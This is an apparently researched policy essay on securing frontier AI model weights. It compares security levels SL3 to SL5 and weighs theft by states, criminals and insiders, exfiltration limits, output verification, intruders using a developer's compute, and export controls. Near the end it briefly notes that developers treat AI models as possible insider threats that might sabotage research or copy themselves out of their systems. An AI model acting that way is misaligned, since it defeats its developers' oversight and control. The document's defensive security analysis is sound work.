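SL4 also calls for confidential computing, which protects the weights even while a chip is using them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that this was the next step, though it wasn't ready for everyday use. It still had gaps two years later, when *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) noted that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor for part of this protection, and that chip makers don't design against physical attacks. New security features take years to reach a finished chip, so a developer has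 to ask for them long before it needs them.

RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" in 2024 and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to adopt SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft covers the parts that take years, such as buildings, hardware and staff vetting.

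Under the draft, a developer would keep its most sensitive weights in enclaves, each inside a single building, on a network with no outside connections. Anything too large for an enclave's narrow outgoing link would have to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this might make training one model across several sites, which developers do now, infeasible.

Nobody has a good estimate of what SL5 would cost. Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work on security at Anthropic, guessed in a February 2024 talk that it would take about a third of an AI company's budget (*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*). Anthropic's compute alone cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. A third of that is about $3 billion, or three times the cost of the most expensive theft RAND considers. But security spending probably doesn't grow in proportion to compute spending,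 since guarding another building full of chips costs much less than buying the chips.

The inconvenience may be harder to accept. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025) said that dividing up information as strictly as American intelligence agencies do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Government clearances take too long, many of the engineers aren't American citizens, and few of them would move to a data centre in the desert. She also said it was an open question whether a company could still serve its model at all under SL5.

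### How fast the weights could leave

RAND's experts argued heatedly about limiting how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Some called it an incredibly useful defence that would barely affect normal work, and others said it would be both ineffective and harmful. The idea depends on simple arithmetic:

time to copy the weights = size of the file ÷ rate at which data can leave

A company that serves customers has to let some data out. DeepSeek's service generated 168 billion tokens in a day, or roughly 670 gigabytes at about four bytes per token. The weights of Mistral Large 4 take up 1,050 gigabytes at 8 bits each. If outgoing data were capped at just enough for DeepSeek's traffic, a thief who could use the full allowance would have the Mistral weights in less than two days. If he could hide pieces of them in only 1% of the traffic, he would need about five months.

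Developers can therefore gain a lot by checking that outgoing answers contain nothing extra. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes such a check as a step from SL3 to SL4. The check is meant to make a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours. Anthropic has built a prototype that verifies its models' output, and the company now signs all its internal token traffic to detect changes.

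Long reasoning makes a model's weights easier to guard as well as more expensive to use. If hidden reasoning makes up 90% of the tokens a model writes and is never sent out, the same chips send out only a tenth as much data. The thief who could use 1% of the traffic would then need more than four years to get the weights out.

### What developers promise

Some developers have publicly committed to protecting their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitment, according to Bengio and colleagues. Even public commitments can leave out important threats. In May 2025, Anthropic changed ASL-3, the security standard for its most capable models, to exclude sophisticated insiders as well as insiders working for a state from the threats it covers. Sophisticated insiders included anyone with standing access to systems that process the weights, or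 the right to request temporary access. SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so Anthropic's standard fell short of it for the insiders best placed to steal the weights.

Anthropic's earlier policy set out the security required at each level of ability and included a commitment to pause development (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The April version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends roughly SL4 for models that could help expert teams make new kinds of biological weapons, but Anthropic promises only that its own protections will be at least as strong as ASL-3. (It revised the definition of these weapons in May.) Anthropic argues that if one developer stops alone to improve its safeguards, the least careful developers will set the pace.

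For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic again recommends about SL4. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their SL5 standard with the same kind of model in mind, so they would want one level higher. At that stage, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious research projects on security and keep logs of all critical development work. It has also set a deadline of July 2027 for most of a long list of security improvements. Anthropic writes that it may become a target of the world's best-resourced attackers "at some point in the future", but Ladish thought in 2024 that developers should already expect this.

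None of these thresholds concerns hacking. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), offensive hacking isn't among the four threats that Anthropic's policy covers, although it accounts for more of the changes in the company's August risk report, including those to the section on weight security, than anything else. The omission is odd because hacking is where a stolen new model seems most likely to give a thief something he couldn't get for free.

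### How far practice falls short

Ladish estimated in February 2024 that most AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. Thiergart gave nearly the same estimate 15 months later, adding that a few might have started on SL4 and that some were much lower. Both estimates were informed guesses, and Thiergart helps lead the SL5 Task Force, which works to raise security levels. But neither thought the typical company could reliably stop a crime syndicate, let alone a state.

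On 29 April 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley asked nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, whether they believed they could robustly secure their weights against China, how many people had access to the weights, and whether they would tell the government about a theft. Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026) gives the deadline for answers as 26 May, while Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* gives it as 20 May.

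The senators wrote that stealing weights is more like stealing a finished product than stealing a blueprint. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because weights need a data centre to run in. The senators asked nine questions, but none was about how the companies stop outsiders from using their own data centres.

### The case for stopping states first

States can do more with stolen weights than anyone else, so preventing theft by states could prevent the most harm. The argument is strongest for a model that automates AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a model to earn its developer more through internal research than through sales. If the developer keeps the model in-house, rival states have no substitute for it. A rival state with enough chips would then have a strong reason to steal the model and the means to use it.

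A developer that starts planning for SL5 only once it has such a model will be years too late, because it can't add secure buildings and chips at short notice.

Thiergart adds the risk of sabotage as a reason to secure weights, one that doesn't depend on how much compute a thief has. If two countries are level in AI research, each has more to gain from sabotaging the other's models, and a delay of weeks might decide who leads. Many measures that keep spies away from the weights also make the weights harder to damage.

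The main difficulty is that one developer can't do much alone to keep a state from getting a frontier model. Suppose five developers have equally useful models and a state has an independent 50% chance of stealing from each. Its chance of getting at least one model is 97%. If one developer cuts its own risk to 5%, the state's chance is still 94%, but if all five do so, it falls to 23%. A developer that spends more on security also has less money to compete with the other four. Ladish thought that commercial incentives might take companies to SL3, and some to SL4, but not to SL5.

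A law could make all five pay. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares seven American security regimes, in fields such as nuclear power and health care, and sets out four approaches for AI. It concludes that legally enforced standards offer the best chance of protection against states but would burden the industry most. Voluntary cooperation would cost companies little but improve security only in places.

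If one developer is far ahead, its own spending on weight security matters much more, because a state that wants the only model able to automate AI research can't steal it from a less careful competitor.

### The case for stopping criminals and insiders first

A developer can buy protection against crime syndicates now, because RAND bases SL3 largely on known methods. RAND recommends that developers usually finish one level before spending heavily on the next, so money spent on SL3 also goes towards SL5. States recruit insiders too, so reducing the number of people who can reach the weights makes theft harder for them.

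Small groups have also broken into large technology companies. Lapsus$, a hacking group that Ladish describes as not far from a bunch of teenagers, stole source code from Nvidia and Microsoft in 2022. It got in by deceiving people and needed no secret software flaws.

Expensive inference wouldn't protect the public from every small group with stolen weights, since some dangerous projects need only advice that costs little to generate. Improving security after a leak also wouldn't get the weights back.

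Some of the useful measures are also cheap. For *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and elsewhere rated possible projects by importance and by value for money. Confidential computing and tamper-resistant hardware for weights came fourth and eighth in importance, but neither was among the six best for value. Those six included standards for testing a company's defences with simulated attacks and plans for responding to a breach. (Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests, although the rankings came from the participants.)

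The strongest argument against this position is that stopping a gang from stealing a closed model prevents little harm if an open-weight model can do the same job a few months later. The position makes much more sense for a model that can do something dangerous that no open-weight model can.

The level of security needed to stop criminals may also be rising. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026 and concludes that AI has largely removed the advantage in labour and tools that state-backed hackers had over individuals. If that is true of attacks on AI companies, a syndicate may soon be able to carry out operations that RAND attributed only to states, and SL3 would no longer stop it. SL3 would still be the first step, but developers who planned to stop there would have to go further.

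### The case for putting compute first

Ord's argument about inference favors spending less on weight security, though he didn't want to base recommendations on it. A country short of chips gains little from stealing a model that is already on sale. Restricting its supply of chips slows every model it runs, including those it trained itself or improved by distillation, which weight security can't affect.

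On this view, spending a billion dollars on an isolated network is poor value when a thief couldn't do much with the weights. Governments should track where chips go, and developers should rely on ordinary good security.

The argument fails for harms that take few tokens. A group that wants one set of instructions, or a spy agency that wants a way into one network, doesn't need many chips. The argument also depends on a chip shortage that may not last. A state could keep the weights until it had more chips, although by then it would probably have better models of its own.

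A thief can also get around a shortage of chips by using the developer's.

### Guarding the chips as well as the weights

An intruder in a developer's network, or an employee, can give the model tasks and take the answers without copying the weights. The developer supplies the chips, the serving software and the newest model. Something similar happened on a small scale at Fireworks AI, where an intruder ran his own workload on the company's development machines.

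Anthropic runs about 30,000 agents at once on its main internal platform. An intruder who took 1% of that capacity would have 300 agents, running on about 30 H100-equivalents under the assumptions used earlier for states' fleets. A crime syndicate with $1 million could not rent that much compute for a year. At 50 tokens per second each, the 300 agents would write about 1.3 billion tokens a day.

Limits on outgoing data don't stop a model's answers from getting out. An answer of 10,000 tokens takes up about 40 kilobytes, while the Mistral file is 26 million times as large. A developer could make the weights nearly impossible to remove and still lose a few pages of text that mattered just as much.

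The developer has one advantage, which is that it can throw an intruder out, whereas it can't recall a stolen file. The intruder's total gain is

tokens gained = tokens per day × days before the developer stops him

A task of 100 million tokens would take the 300 agents less than two hours, and one that needed a hundred times as many would take nearly eight days. Tasks that need more tokens therefore give the developer more time to notice, provided somebody is checking what its chips are doing. For a state without many chips, using the developer's chips may be worth more than having the weights, but only until the developer notices.

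Anthropic recommends that the industry guard against this kind of misuse once models can automate research. Internal tools often have fewer restrictions than the products customers use, and Anthropic thinks that even the chief executive shouldn't be able to do catastrophic harm with them. The logs it plans to keep of development work would help catch both spies and dishonest employees. Thiergart and colleagues treat AI models as possible insider threats too, since a model might try to sabotage research or copy itself out of the developer's systems.

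Customers' access keys need protection too, since they also let a thief use the developer's chips, as the OpenCode breach showed. Spending limits can reduce the loss even when the customer is careless. The key thief described earlier ran up nearly $1 million in under eight hours, and a default limit of $10,000 a day would have prevented about 99% of that. Businesses with large and irregular needs would have to be able to ask for a higher limit.

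Developers also run their models on servers they rent from cloud companies, and a thief will look for the least secure copy. Spending on a developer's own buildings does little good if a cloud partner's are easier to enter. Physical security is becoming a larger part of the problem as companies build and rent more data centres. In October 2026, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres because it was building more of its own.

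### Export controls and weight security

Weight security lowers a state's chance of getting the model, and export controls lower the number of copies it can run. A rough measure of what the state can expect is

expected agents = chance that the theft succeeds × agents its chips can run

Suppose China has a 50% chance of stealing a model and enough chips to run 200,000 agents, assuming each agent needs a hundred times the ordinary amount of inference. The expected number of agents running the stolen model is then 100,000. If the 600,000 H200s that were waiting in Hong Kong entered China, it could run 260,000 agents. American developers would then have to cut the chance of theft to about 38% to bring the expected number back to 100,000.

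In this range, a government can accept weaker protection for weights if it keeps chips scarce, or looser limits on chips if it protects weights well. This no longer works when the state stealing the weights already has more chips than it needs. With ordinary inference, China could run 20 million agents, far more than its spies could keep busy. Taking away half of its chips would barely affect its spying, so only weight security would help.

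It is also the only one of the two that works against small groups, because cloud companies' customer checks are more likely to catch someone renting thousands of chips than someone renting one server.

Weight security can't replace export controls either. Even if no one ever stole another model, China would still have its own, which are only months behind, and every chip it bought would run new models for years.

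Export controls can also give a country more reason to steal model weights if they leave its developers, such as DeepSeek, with too few chips to train a frontier model but plenty to run a stolen one. A government that restricts chips to this degree should expect more attempts at theft and needs better weight security. The controls would make theft less attractive only if the country had too few chips even to run the model well.

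### When each priority is right

Preventing theft by states should come first when a developer has, or will soon have, an unreleased model that greatly speeds up research and that nobody else can match. A hostile state must also have enough chips to run it. If several developers have equally good models, putting states first is right only if a law or an agreement makes all of them improve their security together.

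A developer that hasn't yet reached SL3 should usually focus first on stopping criminals and insiders. The case for this is strongest when tests show that its model can help with a mass-casualty weapon or a major attack for less than about $100,000 of inference, and no open-weight model can. If an open-weight model can, the developer still has commercial reasons to protect its weights, but the public gains little from the extra spending.

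Restricting access to compute deserves priority over securing weights when the model is already on sale, free models are a few months behind it, and the feared harm requires a huge amount of inference. The government must also be able to keep chips scarce, and limiting a country's fleet is much easier than stopping someone from renting one server.

A developer can be in more than one of these situations if, for example, it sells one model to millions of people and uses a better one only for its own research. SL3 may be enough for the model it sells, because that model will soon have free competitors. The research model doesn't have to serve customers, so the developer would lose much less business by isolating it. The developer should start on the buildings and chips needed for isolation now, because they take years and the model may be ready sooner.
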